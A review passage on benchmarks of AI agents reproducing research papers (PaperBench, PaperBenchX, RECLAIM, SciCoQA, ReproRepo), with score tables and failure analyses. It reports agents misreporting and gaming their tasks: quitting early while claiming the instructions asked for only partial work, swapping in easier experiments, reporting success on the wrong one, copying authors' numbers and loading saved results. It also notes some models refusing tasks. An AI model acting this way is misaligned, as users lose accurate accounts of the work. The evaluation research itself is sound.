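Starace and colleagues tested six models on all 20 papers, with three runs per paper and up to 12 hours per run. Their main scaffold, BasicAgent, gave each model a command line, a web browser and tools for running Python and reading long files. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average score, 21.0%. The table also includes a second scaffold, IterativeAgent, which did not let the model stop early.

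| Model | Scaffold | Overall | Code written | Code executed | Result matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | BasicAgent | 21.0% | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| o1 | BasicAgent | 13.2% | 19.5% | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | BasicAgent | 6.0% | 9.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | BasicAgent | 4.1% | 7.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | BasicAgent | 3.2% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| o3-mini | BasicAgent | 2.6% | 5.1% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
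| o1 | IterativeAgent | 24.4% | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| o1 (36 hours) | IterativeAgent | 26.0% | 42.4% | 7.4% | 1.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | IterativeAgent | 16.1% | 27.5% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| o3-mini | IterativeAgent | 8.5% | 16.4% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Nearly all the credit came from writing code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet met about a third of the code requirements, by weight, but under 1% of the result requirements. People also struggled with results. In a trial on three papers, the best attempts by researchers who had or were pursuing machine learning PhDs scored 72.4% on code and 8.9% on results.

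The table also roughly shows how the real rubrics divide their weight. GPT-4o earned almost nothing for execution or results, so its overall score of 4.1% must come almost entirely from its 7.7% on code. This implies code has about half the total weight, and the same estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is closer to three-fifths. So an agent that wrote flawless code for every paper but never ran it would score somewhere above 50%, much as in the invented example.

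Scores varied widely between papers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet in BasicAgent averaged 41% on a paper about estimating the parameters of simulations and 5% on one about training reinforcement learning agents in parallel. Scores also varied between runs on the same paper. Three runs of o3-mini in IterativeAgent on the simulation paper scored 68%, 54% and 14%. Starace and colleagues recommend several runs per paper for this reason, and a single good attempt is weak evidence of what an agent can usually do.

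### Agents that stopped early

Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often ended its run long before the 12 hours were up, reporting either that it had finished or that it had met a problem it could not solve. In early trials, some models described a plan and never carried it out, and others didn't read the whole paper. OpenAI's o1 tended to put several programs into one long message and submit that as its answer. Starace and colleagues rewrote the instructions and renamed the submission command "end task" to discourage this, but most models still stopped early, usually claiming that the instructions had asked for only a partial reproduction.

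IterativeAgent removed the command for ending the task and told the model at each turn to take only the next step. This nearly doubled o1's score, from 13.2% to 24.4%, and more than tripled o3-mini's, from 2.6% to 8.5%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 21.0% to 16.1%. Starace and colleagues suspect that the new prompts suited OpenAI's models better, and that Claude might have beaten o1 if they had removed the command without changing the prompts. They did not run that test, so the results don't separate the effect of the extra time from the effect of the prompts.

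With the extra time, o1's score on written code rose from 19.5% to 43.3%. Its score on executed code went from 5.7% to 4.5%, a difference small enough to be chance, and it still matched no results. Stopping early therefore explains why o1 had written so little code, but not why the code reproduced none of the papers' results. Tripling the time limit to 36 hours helped only slightly. On four papers for which the testers graded o1's work at intervals, its score mostly stopped rising after the first hour.

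Starace and colleagues conclude that the models could write multi-step plans but failed to carry them out. None of the agents planned well for the time available. A researcher with 12 hours and one small GPU would probably first get a reduced version of the main experiment running, then add to it. An agent that writes code for every experiment before testing any of it can collect many code leaves, but it finds its mistakes too late to fix them.

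### The code-only variant

Starace and colleagues also released PaperBench Code-Dev, a version that skips the second run and grades only the code leaves. Agents don't need a GPU for it, and grading costs about 85% less. Using IterativeAgent, o1 scored 43.4% on this version.

The variant drops 4,642 of the 8,316 leaves, including every one about results. The agent in the invented example would score 100% because it wrote all the required code, even though it reproduced nothing. The judge has to decide whether code is correct by reading it, and this is the kind of requirement it grades least accurately. A training loop that looks right may crash at the first step or fail to learn anything, and Starace and colleagues acknowledge that in practice nobody can fully establish that code is correct without running it.

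They compared o1's scores on the two versions and found a weak correlation of 0.48, where 1 would mean that the scores rise together in a perfectly straight line. The best-fitting line was

full score = 0.45 × code-only score + 0.05.

The fitted line predicts a full score of 24.5% for a code-only score of 43.4%. This is almost exactly o1's average, but a line fitted this way always passes through the average, so the match doesn't show that its predictions are accurate. The square of the correlation is a better guide. It is about 0.23, so differences in the code-only score account for less than a quarter of the variation in the full score. The code-only variant is useful for quick comparisons while developing an agent. A published "PaperBench" score is hard to interpret without knowing which version was used, because the same agent can score almost twice as high on the code-only version.

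### PaperBench in OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI has reported PaperBench results in its system cards, which describe safety tests of its models. *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (December 2025) covers ten of the benchmark's papers, each of which needs less than 10 gigabytes of external data. The models had one attempt per paper and no web browsing. GPT-5.2-Codex did better than any earlier OpenAI model, but the card's text ranks the models without giving their scores. The scores would not be comparable with the 21.0% from the full test anyway, because the papers and rules were different. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.2-Codex did not reach its threshold for "High" capability in AI self-improvement, which is the level of a capable mid-career research engineer.

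By March 2026, PaperBench was no longer on OpenAI's list of self-improvement tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists three tests, which cover changes to OpenAI's own code, diagnosing past research problems, and machine learning competitions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), from April, adds a test of finding bugs in real research experiments but also leaves out PaperBench. OpenAI gives no reason for the omission.

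OpenAI revised the whole set of tests for GPT-5.6 Sol, explaining that models were close to the maximum score on one older test and that another contained problems nobody could solve under the test conditions. The new set includes training a small language model faster and improving an existing model with further training. In tasks like these, the agent has to improve a measured result as much as it can rather than reproduce a published finding. The new set doesn't include PaperBench either.

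These three cards therefore contain no current PaperBench figure. The 2025 scores are a poor guide to what agents can do now, because they come from models several generations old and agents have since become much better at rerunning released code. A new score would also be harder to interpret, because the authors' code for almost all 20 papers is online and a model trained after 2024 may have learned some of it. The list of forbidden sites does not prevent an agent from using what the model remembers. Starace and colleagues thought such memorization was unlikely to have affected the models they tested but expected it to become a problem for later ones.

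### PaperBenchX, a stricter test in other sciences

The best recent evidence from this kind of test comes mostly from outside machine learning. *PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026), from the company UniPat AI and Peking University, has 93 tasks, each based on a different paper. Most are about antennas or optical components, and the rest come from chemistry, materials science, biology and robotics. The agent must rebuild one key experiment from each paper, usually as a simulation in the field's specialist software. Time limits range from 4 to 72 hours, with a median of 7.

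PaperBenchX gives agents more help than PaperBench in one respect, because its task specifications set out which experiment to reproduce, under which conditions and with what evidence. A PaperBench agent has to work out from the paper what the graders will look for. The PaperBenchX team also had an expert complete every task first, so each is known to be possible within the task's limits. PaperBench has no such solutions, and the closest substitute is the authors' own code, which Starace and colleagues found was often incomplete or faulty.

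The grading is stricter. The testers delete all the output the agent has produced, restore only its submitted files in a clean environment, disconnect the network and run its script again. This exposes submissions that load saved results instead of recomputing them. Each conclusion must rest on files from this run. If an agent claims that a simulation converged, meaning that its answer settled down as the calculation became finer, the files must include a record of the convergence. A written report can point the judge to evidence but doesn't count as evidence itself. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also one of the models tested, so it graded its own work. Its grading is supported by automatic checks of things like units and numerical tolerances.

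The rubrics contain 3,168 criteria in three stages. Modeling covers the assumptions and parameters of the experiment, execution covers running it properly, and validation covers whether the processed results support the paper's claim. A task counts as fully reproduced if its weighted score is above 90%.

| Model | Scaffold | Mean score | Fully reproduced | Modeling | Execution | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
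| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 59.1% | 14.0% | 72.7% | 69.4% | 52.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 58.2% | 12.9% | 71.0% | 69.9% | 51.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code | 58.0% | 11.8% | 72.1% | 69.0% | 50.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 55.1% | 9.7% | 69.9% | 71.2% | 45.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 52.5% | 7.5% | 67.0% | 67.2% | 47.8% |
| Kimi-K3 | Claude Code | 49.2% | 7.5% | 62.4% | 60.7% | 42.3% |
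| Qwen3.8-Max | Claude Code | 46.8% | 5.4% | 64.4% | 61.0% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Claude Code | 45.5% | 7.5% | 59.9% | 57.5% | 41.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | Claude Code | 40.8% | 7.5% | 51.1% | 51.9% | 37.1% |
| HY3 | Claude Code | 27.5% | 2.2% | 36.8% | 40.6% | 19.7% |

GPT-6 Astra had the highest mean score, 59.1%, but fully reproduced only 13 of the 93 tasks. The two Fable models scored slightly lower, but their scores include work by Claude Opus 5, which took over the tasks they refused (12% for Fable 5.1 and 14% for Fable 5).

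The ten agents made 930 attempts at 93 tasks. Of these attempts, 80 were full reproductions, all from the same 22 tasks, and no agent fully reproduced any of the other 71. Validation was the weakest stage for every agent. Of the 304 attempts that scored at least 80% on both of the first two stages, modeling and execution, only 53 passed the 90% mark overall.

This pattern resembles the one in PaperBench, but the two benchmarks weight the scores differently. The overall PaperBenchX scores in the table lie closer to the validation scores than to the other two, so validation must have more than half the weight on average. In PaperBench, code has about that share. An agent that builds and runs a plausible experiment but gets the wrong answer will therefore lose much more of its score on PaperBenchX.

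### Experiments that run but give the wrong answer

One PaperBenchX task is to reproduce an eight-antenna system for a smartphone. GPT-6 Astra built and ran the design in the specialist software and matched several secondary measurements, such as the isolation between antennas. But the design missed the paper's main target because it reflected too much of the signal at the frequencies that matter. GPT-6 Astra had also recorded a critical length as a reference value without using it in the antenna model. It scored 43.5% on the task.

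Another task is to simulate a component that passes light into an optical chip. GPT-6 Astra received full marks for execution and 41.9% for validation. In one of its calculations, only about 5% of the light of one polarization got through. Kimi-K3 had the best modeling score on this task, but one of its main calculations returned "not a number", the value a computer gives when a result is undefined. *PaperBenchX* recommends testing a single case before launching all 39 variants, which would have exposed such faults early.

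Machine learning code can fail without crashing. A configuration file may contain a setting that the training program never reads, or the loss may become "not a number" partway through a long run.

Across the ten agents, the number of turns hardly correlated with the score. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored almost the same, although Fable 5.1 averaged 113 turns per task and GPT-6 Astra 349. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used 373 turns and scored 14 points lower than GPT-6 Astra. Ten agents are too few to establish much, and they differ in more than the length of their runs, but the result is consistent with the 36-hour runs of o1. An agent that misunderstands the experiment early on may spend the rest of its time refining the wrong one.

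### How far this applies to machine learning papers

Only a handful of the 93 tasks are close to machine learning, all of them in robotics and embodied AI, where a model controls a robot or moves through a simulated building. One of these concerns MapGPT, a method that helps a language model navigate by giving it a map in text form. These tasks are too few to support a separate conclusion about machine learning. Average scores across all ten agents varied widely by subject, from 34% on radio-frequency filters to 84% on computational materials science.

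Agents may get better results on machine learning papers because the experiments mostly use the same few programming libraries, and language models are trained on a great deal of code that uses them. Rebuilding an antenna, by contrast, requires physical choices in specialist software, and a wrong choice can produce a convincing simulation of the wrong object. But training a model can take far more computing than most of these simulations, and its results vary with the random seed. Many machine learning papers also contain dozens of experiments, while each PaperBenchX task covers one.

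The rise from 21.0% on PaperBench to 59.1% on PaperBenchX does not measure progress, because the two tests differ in subject and scope and their rubrics reward different things. The stage scores aren't comparable either. GPT-6 Astra's 52.8% on validation includes credit for processing the output correctly, whereas a result leaf in PaperBench passes only if the finding itself appears. The order of difficulty does seem to carry over. Agents of very different strength, in different fields and under different graders, all did better at building an experiment than at getting the published result from it. Current agents probably show the same gap on machine learning papers, but PaperBenchX does not measure how large it is there.

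## How success falls when code or weights are missing

Agents can rerun nearly every paper in CORE-Bench but reproduce few of the results in PaperBench. The two tests use different papers and grade them differently, so the gap doesn't show how much missing code matters. RECLAIM, published in September 2026, allows a fairer comparison. Salunkhe and colleagues gave the same four agents 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and graded every attempt by the same rules. Of these papers, 34 came with code, data and weights, 33 came without weights, and 33 came without code.

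### How RECLAIM works

The papers came from the 620 in the automated check that reported experiments and had accessible artifacts. Salunkhe and colleagues drew a pool of 200, checked by hand which artifacts were available, and dropped papers that depended on a paid service such as a commercial language model. They did not reproduce the results themselves, so the artifacts may not give the published numbers.

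The agent has the target result but must work out from the paper which settings produced it. The scaffold is deliberately simple, with a command line, tools for editing files and a tool for running commands on a GPU. The agent can open a web page if it has the address, but it can search only for software documentation. It has at most 300 rounds, each of which may include several commands.

Each paper also comes with a budget of 8, 32 or 96 H100-hours, depending on how much computing the target seems to need. The agent decides when to reserve a GPU and for how long, and the whole reservation counts against this budget, including time the agent spends reading or thinking.

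The four models were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, MiniMax-M2.7 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. Each tried every paper once. An attempt counted as a confirmed reproduction if a judge could trace the agent's number to an experiment the agent had run and found that the number met the target. For most papers, that meant being within 5% of the published value.

### Success rates

The judge confirmed 73 reproductions in 400 attempts. The last column gives the average grade on a scale from 0 to 10, where 8 or more counts as a reproduction.

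| Agent | Code, data and weights (34 papers) | No weights (33) | No code (33) | All 100 | Mean grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14 (41%) | 9 (27%) | 4 (12%) | 27% | 5.13 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 9 (26%) | 9 (27%) | 5 (15%) | 23% | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 5 (15%) | 6 (18%) | 2 (6%) | 13% | 3.51 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3 (9%) | 5 (15%) | 2 (6%) | 10% | 3.03 |
| All agents | 23% | 22% | 10% | 18% | 4.17 |

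The best rate fell from 41% with everything released to 27% without weights and 15% without code, but only DeepSeek-V4-Flash did worse at each step. The other three agents did slightly better without weights than with them, and the averages for all four agents in those two conditions were almost equal, at 23% and 22%.

The evidence that missing weights matter is weak, even for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Its success rate fell from 41% to 27% on papers without weights, a drop of 1.2 standard errors, and researchers usually require about 2 before ruling out chance. The effect of missing code is much better established. The same agent's success rate fell from 41% to 12% on papers without code, a drop of 2.7 standard errors, and all four agents had their lowest success rate and lowest mean grade on those papers.

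Having to train the model first made little difference, partly because when weights are released, agents can fail by measuring the wrong model. Agents measured the wrong artifact in 18 of 136 attempts when everything was available and in 9 of 132 when the weights were missing. Without weights, they more often ran the right experiment but did not match the published number, in 37 attempts compared with 24 when everything was available.

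The stronger agents also stood out more in partial successes than in full reproductions. A grade of 6 or 7 usually means that the agent measured the right quantity in a sound experiment but missed the target. On papers without weights, Muse Spark 1.2 scored 6 or higher in 23 of 33 attempts, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 22, and MiniMax-M2.7 in nine. The share of full reproductions on these papers varied less, from 15% to 27%.

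RECLAIM includes far more papers without code than a random sample of NeurIPS 2025 papers would. If its three groups of papers had the same proportions as at the conference, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's overall success rate would be about 30% instead of 27%.

### Hiding code from the same paper

The three groups contain different papers, so something other than the missing code could explain the lower scores. Agents did worse on larger experiments, and RECLAIM estimates that the targets of the papers without code take 630 H100-hours in total, against 143 for the papers with everything released. But this difference in computing explains only a small part of the gap. Eight papers without code were in the largest size class, where agents succeeded once in 48 attempts across all groups. Leaving those eight out would raise the success rate without code from 10% to 12% or 13%, still well below 23%.

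A better way to isolate the effect of missing code is to remove code from a paper that has it. Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Reproduction to Replication* with a test called AutoExperiment. They took working code for four papers, chose 85 functions (self-contained pieces of a program), and hid one to five at a time. The agent had to write the missing functions from the paper's description, run the experiment and get within 5% of the original result.

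Pass rates fell from about 36% with one function missing to under 10% with two, and were close to zero with five. A steep fall would be expected if every function has to be right. An agent with an independent 36% chance on each function would succeed 0.36² ≈ 13% of the time with two missing and 0.36⁵ ≈ 0.6% with five. The paper's text also became more important with more code missing, since the remaining code gave fewer clues about what the missing functions should do.

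AutoExperiment uses only four papers, and its pass rates are out of date because its models date from 2024 and early 2025. It is now mainly useful as evidence that missing code itself lowers success, because the papers stay the same while the amount of missing code changes. The calculation also suggests why a modest improvement in writing single functions could help a lot with whole methods. If an agent had a 90% chance of getting each function right, independently of the others, its chance of getting five functions right would be 59%.

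### Where the attempts failed

Salunkhe and colleagues had a language model read the logs and give each run one of nine labels for its main outcome or problem. Many runs had several problems, so the counts are approximate. One confirmed reproduction received the wrong-artifact label, so the first row adds up to 72 instead of 73.

| Main outcome or problem | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Muse Spark 1.2 | Qwen3.6-27B | MiniMax-M2.7 | All |
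|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced | 27 | 22 | 13 | 10 | 72 |
| Faithful run, result outside tolerance | 26 | 27 | 16 | 7 | 76 |
| Method rebuilt but never checked | 13 | 7 | 16 | 27 | 63 |
| Wrong experiment | 9 | 10 | 11 | 16 | 46 |
| Wrong released artifact measured | 6 | 15 | 4 | 13 | 38 |
| Run ended before producing a number | 2 | 4 | 19 | 6 | 31 |
| Build and dependency failures | 1 | 4 | 8 | 11 | 24 |
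| No experiment launched | 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 13 |
| Number copied from the authors' files | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| No label | 13 | 3 | 10 | 2 | 28 |

The two stronger agents, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Muse Spark 1.2, failed later than the other two. Together they had 5 build failures, compared with 19 for the other two, and 6 runs that ended without a number, compared with 25. They had more faithful runs that missed the target, 53 compared with 23.

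**Rebuilt but never checked.** A paper usually reports an older baseline's score alongside its new method's. Someone rebuilding the code can run the baseline first. If its score is wrong, the fault is probably in the data, the network or the training, since the baseline contains none of the paper's new ideas. On a paper about classifying images when some classes have few examples, MiniMax-M2.7's baseline reached 54.2% accuracy, compared with 61.4% in the paper. The agent printed the two numbers side by side and carried on with the same code. By then its version of the full method had reached 40.8%, against a target of 65.9%, and the agent never closed the gap in the baseline. Of the 63 runs with this label, 38 were on papers without code. In the other 25, the agent wrote its own version of something even though the authors had released code.

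**The wrong experiment.** Some agents replaced the target experiment with an easier one. One paper compared several ways of finding circuits, the parts of a language model responsible for a particular behavior. Before writing any code, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose a method other than the target one because the alternative was the "cleanest to implement", and it never measured the target method.

Qwen3.6-27B reported success on the wrong experiment because it misunderstood a bug it had found. The paper was about planning delivery routes, and the target was a route 3.25% longer than the best known one, with a component called MVDF turned off. The paper's script had a bug that turned MVDF on even when the user set it to "False". The agent ran the script with both settings and got 2.86% each time, which is the paper's figure with MVDF turned on. It correctly identified the bug but concluded that MVDF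 had been off in both runs, and reported success.

At least one of the 46 cases looks more like a grading error. DeepSeek-V4-Flash evaluated a released object-detection model and got exactly the published 46.3%. The judge rejected this because the target's description mentioned a training run. But under RECLAIM's instructions, agents should evaluate a released model instead of retraining it when its score is the main result. The estimated 0.64 H100-hours would also be very little compute for training a detector of that kind.

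Agents sometimes measured the wrong artifact, meaning a different model, dataset or data split from the one in the target. The two stronger agents made this mistake 21 times and the two weaker agents 17 times. The stronger agents may have had no advantage because the mistake rarely causes an error that the agent has to fix. For seven papers, the settings released with the model differed from those in the paper.

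TabDPT is a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The current version of its code loads a newer model than the one in the paper, so an agent that downloaded the latest version could have run the whole evaluation on the wrong model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash detected the mismatch and went back to the last version that used the original model. The evaluation script then crashed on five of the datasets. After the agent fixed the fault, all four results came within 0.002 of the published ones.

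**Build failures.** RECLAIM ran on Nvidia GH200 machines, which have ARM processors. Many machine learning libraries offer prebuilt versions only for the more common Intel and AMD processors. The lack of ARM versions caused five of MiniMax-M2.7's eight build failures on papers with everything released. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the same problem. On one paper, it compiled the missing library itself. On another, it wrote a substitute and tested it on a single example, and the judge disqualified the result.

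An incompatible library can also corrupt data without causing a crash. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash tried to reproduce a robot-control paper, a mismatch between two simulation libraries corrupted the training data during conversion. The agent discovered this in round 233, after it had trained a model on the corrupted data, and spent the rest of its budget on the problem.

The most common label, **faithful runs outside tolerance**, applied to 76 runs. Nobody reproduced the same papers by hand on the same machines, so it is impossible to tell how many of these misses came from the agent rather than from random variation or a mistake in the paper.

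One attempt concerned SemCoT, a method for shortening a language model's reasoning. The target was about 46% accuracy on arithmetic word problems. MiniMax-M2.7 ran the paper's own code, which crashed on the first run but reported that it had finished normally. The agent found the error in the log, fixed it and got 39%. It had also noticed that the test file supplied with the code contained 200 problems, although the paper mentions 300. Repeating the full experiment with all 300 would have taken about 2.1 H100-hours. The agent had 31 left, but it decided against a rerun and reported the 39%.

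### Why so much computing time went unused

The SemCoT run was an extreme case, but other attempts also left much of their compute unused. Failed attempts used an average of 29% of their compute grant, and all attempts together used 1,888 of the 10,208 H100-hours available.

This is partly because the grants were generous. RECLAIM's estimates imply that running every target once with every agent would take about 4,600 hours, or 45% of the total granted. But the agents used only about two-fifths of those 4,600 hours. On the 12 papers with the largest grants, they used 6% of the grant, roughly a ninth of the estimated need. The estimates are rough, since only 20 of the 100 came directly from the papers, but errors in them are unlikely to explain such a large shortfall.

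A larger grant would therefore have helped few of these attempts. Salunkhe and colleagues suspect that papers with larger experiments are also more complicated, because they more often require a full training run, while many with smaller experiments only require testing a finished model. An agent that has chosen the wrong experiment or written a faulty baseline won't fix the mistake by training for longer. It could use the spare hours to test its assumptions, for example by running the baseline or trying a second interpretation of an unclear setting.

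The instructions may have discouraged this. They told agents to use only as much of the budget as the real experiment needed, and not to add random seeds or larger versions just to use it up. But they also told agents to treat a miss as the start of debugging, and not to quit while they had budget left and an untried fix in mind. Several agents followed the advice about saving budget more closely than the advice about persisting.

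Some agents did not choose to stop. In 31 runs, the program was working but the run ended before it produced a number, sometimes because it hit a time or memory limit. Another 13 agents spent their rounds reading, downloading and searching without launching the experiment. Ten of those 13 were working on papers without code.

Agents also stop early on tasks other than reproducing papers. Salunkhe and colleagues cite MirrorCode, a 2026 test in which agents rebuild whole programs by observing how the originals behave. In that test, 97.4% of runs ended before using half of their token budget (the amount of text the model may process), and agents tended to submit as soon as the visible tests passed. In RECLAIM the agent knows the number it has to reach, so an agent that stops after a clear miss can't have mistaken it for a pass, as a MirrorCode agent could after passing the visible tests.

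It is unclear how many more results agents would reproduce if they kept working. In PaperBench, preventing o1 from ending its run nearly doubled its score but produced no results that matched the papers'. RECLAIM tested much newer agents and has no comparable experiment with different instructions.

### What successful agents did

Of the 73 successful runs, 58 (79%) used the authors' own entry point, the script that starts the experiment, compared with 160 (54%) of the 299 failed runs that had labels. This comparison overstates the benefit of using the script, because papers without released code usually have no such script and were also the hardest to reproduce. Every agent had instructions to run the original script where possible, so the difference also partly reflects whether the script worked.

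Muse Spark 1.2 read the authors' training script for TAMI, a method for predicting links in networks that change over time, and found an error. The paper sets a parameter called gamma to 0.9. The script accepted this value but never passed it to the model, which used 0.5 without warning. Muse Spark 1.2 corrected the script and trained with five random seeds, reaching an average precision of 98.90%, compared with the published 98.89%.

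DeepSeek-V4-Flash found a similar fault in the code for LayerNorm Scaling, a change to how language models process signals between layers. The authors had renamed an option in capital letters, but the program converted the user's choice to lower case before checking it against that name, so the new method never switched on. The agent found the mismatch by comparing the code with an older copy in the paper's supplement. It fixed the check and confirmed that the model's output changed before using any GPU time for training.

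The fixed model reached a perplexity of 24.93 (lower is better), which counted as a reproduction of the paper's 25.76. But the agent's baseline reached 25.07, so the method improved perplexity by only 0.14, compared with 0.97 in the paper. Because the baseline was also within 5% of the paper's result, matching that result is weak evidence that the method works. The judge noted the smaller improvement as a deviation and attributed it to using a single seed.

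When successful agents had to rebuild part of a method, they checked that part against a number in the paper before using much computing time. Quick trials on a small amount of data distinguished success from failure less clearly, appearing in 45 of the 73 successful runs and 148 of the 299 failed ones. These trials show that the program runs, which is a much weaker test than matching a known number.

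An agent can check a replacement component carefully and still fail to reproduce a paper's result. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was working on a paper about training mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each input. It replaced an attention component that wouldn't run on the ARM machine. The substitute produced undefined values because it used the opposite convention for marking which words the model can use. The agent found and corrected the mismatch, then confirmed that the new version gave the same losses as the original component. But a time limit it had set itself stopped its baseline run too early, and it reported that it had not reproduced the result.

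### Why the rates are so far below CORE-Bench's

On papers with everything released, the best agent in RECLAIM succeeded 41% of the time, while most of the agents that Nadgir and colleagues tested on CORE-Bench v1.1 scored above 80%. Much of this difference probably comes from how the researchers chose the papers. CORE-Bench includes only quick experiments whose code its makers had already run, while RECLAIM just requires that the artifacts be available.

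The two tests also use different target numbers. A RECLAIM agent has to match the paper's results, while a CORE-Bench agent only has to match the output of the released code. If the authors changed their code after publication or left out a setting, a perfect rerun passes CORE-Bench but fails RECLAIM.

RECLAIM's ARM machines made installation harder, and its scaffold was simpler than Codex CLI or Claude Code. Salunkhe and colleagues used the same scaffold for every model to avoid favoring any of them, but it may also have limited some models' performance, much as CORE-Agent limited GPT-5.4's on CORE-Bench.

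Salunkhe and colleagues also used weaker models. They left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, so they tested none of the models that did best on CORE-Bench. The choice of model clearly matters in RECLAIM, since DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced 14 of the 34 papers that had released everything and MiniMax-M2.7 reproduced only three. The best current agents would therefore probably achieve higher rates.

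How much better is hard to predict, because no one has run the same agent on both tests under the same conditions. RECLAIM's agents also made only one attempt per paper, so small differences between them could be chance. All four models came out after the papers, so they may have learned some of the released code in training. If so, part of the higher success rate on papers with code than on papers without it would come from memory.

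## Filling in details the paper leaves out

A program needs an exact instruction for everything it does, from how it rescales the input to when it stops training, but a conference paper has room for only some of these. Authors leave out what seems routine and simplify the rest so that people can follow it. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) notes that the person who writes the text may not be the one who wrote the code, or the code may change after the text is finished. Many programs therefore fit the same description and can give different results.

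People had trouble reproducing papers with missing details before agents did. Salunkhe and colleagues cite one long effort that reproduced 162 of 255 papers without the authors' code, and several studies that blame failed reproductions on missing code, missing data and vague descriptions of experiments. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues had agents try to reproduce social science results without the original code, and traced the failures to both the agents' mistakes and gaps in the papers.

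### Kinds of missing detail

Papers often leave out hyperparameters. *ReproRepo*, a test described below, includes the repository for a paper on Discrete Adversarial Training, a way of training image classifiers. The paper's most prominent result comes from a large model, MAE-ViT-H, but an agent found that the repository had a training command only for a smaller one, ViT-B/16. Anyone can download and test the trained MAE-ViT-H, but they would have to guess the hyperparameters to repeat its training.

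A user of the same repository wanted to run MAE-ViT-H on new images and had to guess how to rescale the pixel values and which model definition to load. The smaller model worked and MAE-ViT-H did not, so the user asked the authors how the two models' requirements differed.

The data split can also be unclear, as with SemCoT, whose released test file has 100 fewer problems than the paper mentions.

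Gaps in the evaluation protocol can stop a reproduction at the last step. The README for a reconstruction method called MST gives a command for testing it on real measurements. Users found that the authors seemed to have copied the command from the instructions for simulated data, and that it crashed because real measurements have a different format.

In other cases the information is there, but the code contradicts it. One repository in SciCoQA uses FiLM, a way of adjusting a network's internal signals. According to the paper, the network computes a scale σ and a shift μ and turns each signal f into

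σ × f + μ.

The code first passes σ and μ through a sigmoid, whose output always lies between 0 and 1. The code can therefore multiply a signal only by a number below 1 and add only a positive shift, while the formula in the paper has no such limits. An agent that follows the paper will build a different network from the one in the repository.

Published code often lacks even a list of the software it requires. *Position: More Rigorous Software Engineering Would Improve Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Wolter and Veeramacheneni, 2025) found the standard files for such a list in only 39.2% of the repositories linked from ICML 2024 papers, though some of the others may list their software elsewhere.

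### How often paper and code disagree

Baumgärtner and Gurevych collected 92 real mismatches between paper and code, covering 72 papers, from GitHub issues and reports by people who had tried to reproduce a paper. They included only mismatches that meaningfully changed the method, leaving out ordinary bugs, routine engineering details and default settings that a user can change. In 55% of cases, the code did something different from what the paper described. In the rest, the code lacked a step described in the paper or contained an important step that the paper didn't mention.

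For 20 papers on language and vision, the researchers also checked mismatches that models had reported but that were not yet in the dataset. Together with the mismatches already recorded, this made 129, or more than six per paper. The average for papers in general may be lower, because all 20 were already in the dataset. Most of the 129 had not been recorded before this check, which suggests that counts based on user reports are far too low.

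Models find fewer than half of the known mismatches between a paper and its code. Baumgärtner and Gurevych gave 22 models the paper and code in a single prompt and asked for a list of mismatches. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 46.7% of the 92. The models' reports were usually correct. On the 20 papers, 88% of GPT-5's reports and 95% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's were correct, but each model found at most about half of the mismatches. A researcher can check a false report and dismiss it, but has nothing to alert them to a mismatch the model missed.

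Models had the most trouble finding steps that are in the code but missing from the paper. To find a step missing from the code, a model can check the code for each step the paper describes. Finding a step missing from the paper is harder because any program contains hundreds of details that nobody would expect a paper to mention, and the model has to recognize the few that affect the result. Models also did worse on long inputs, and most did worse on recent papers, so some of their success on older ones may have come from memory.

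SciCoQA's models could only read the code, but an agent can also run it. One of RECLAIM's agents did this to confirm that the LayerNorm Scaling option never switched on. The 46.7% figure is therefore a poor estimate of what a current agent could find with time to experiment.

### What agents find in ReproRepo

Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) used GitHub issues on a much larger scale in *ReproRepo*. They started from 12,686 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2022, NeurIPS 2024 and ICLR 2026 and kept the 1,149 that had a usable repository and at least one issue about reproducing the work, which gave them 7,553 issues. In every group of papers, 52% to 59% of the issues concerned a setup that differed from the paper's without necessarily causing a crash, such as a missing model file or a wrong configuration. The count of 1,149 can't be used to estimate how many papers have problems, because few people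 try to run most repositories and fewer still report what went wrong.

The agent received the paper and the repository as it was when the user reported the problem, or in its current state if the issue was still open. It had no internet access and was not allowed to run anything. It listed the problems it expected users to run into, most likely first. A judge based on GPT-5.5 compared the first ten with the real issues, which the agent had not seen. An exact match had to describe the same problem with the same trigger. A looser "semantic" match only had to describe a closely related problem, such as another fault in the same evaluation script.

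The table shows the results for ICLR 2026. The columns for related matches also include exact ones.

| Agent | Issues matched exactly | Issues matched exactly or related | Papers with at least one exact match | Papers with at least one exact or related match | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (Codex) | 25.4% | 58.1% | 59.7% | 89.7% | $1.26 |
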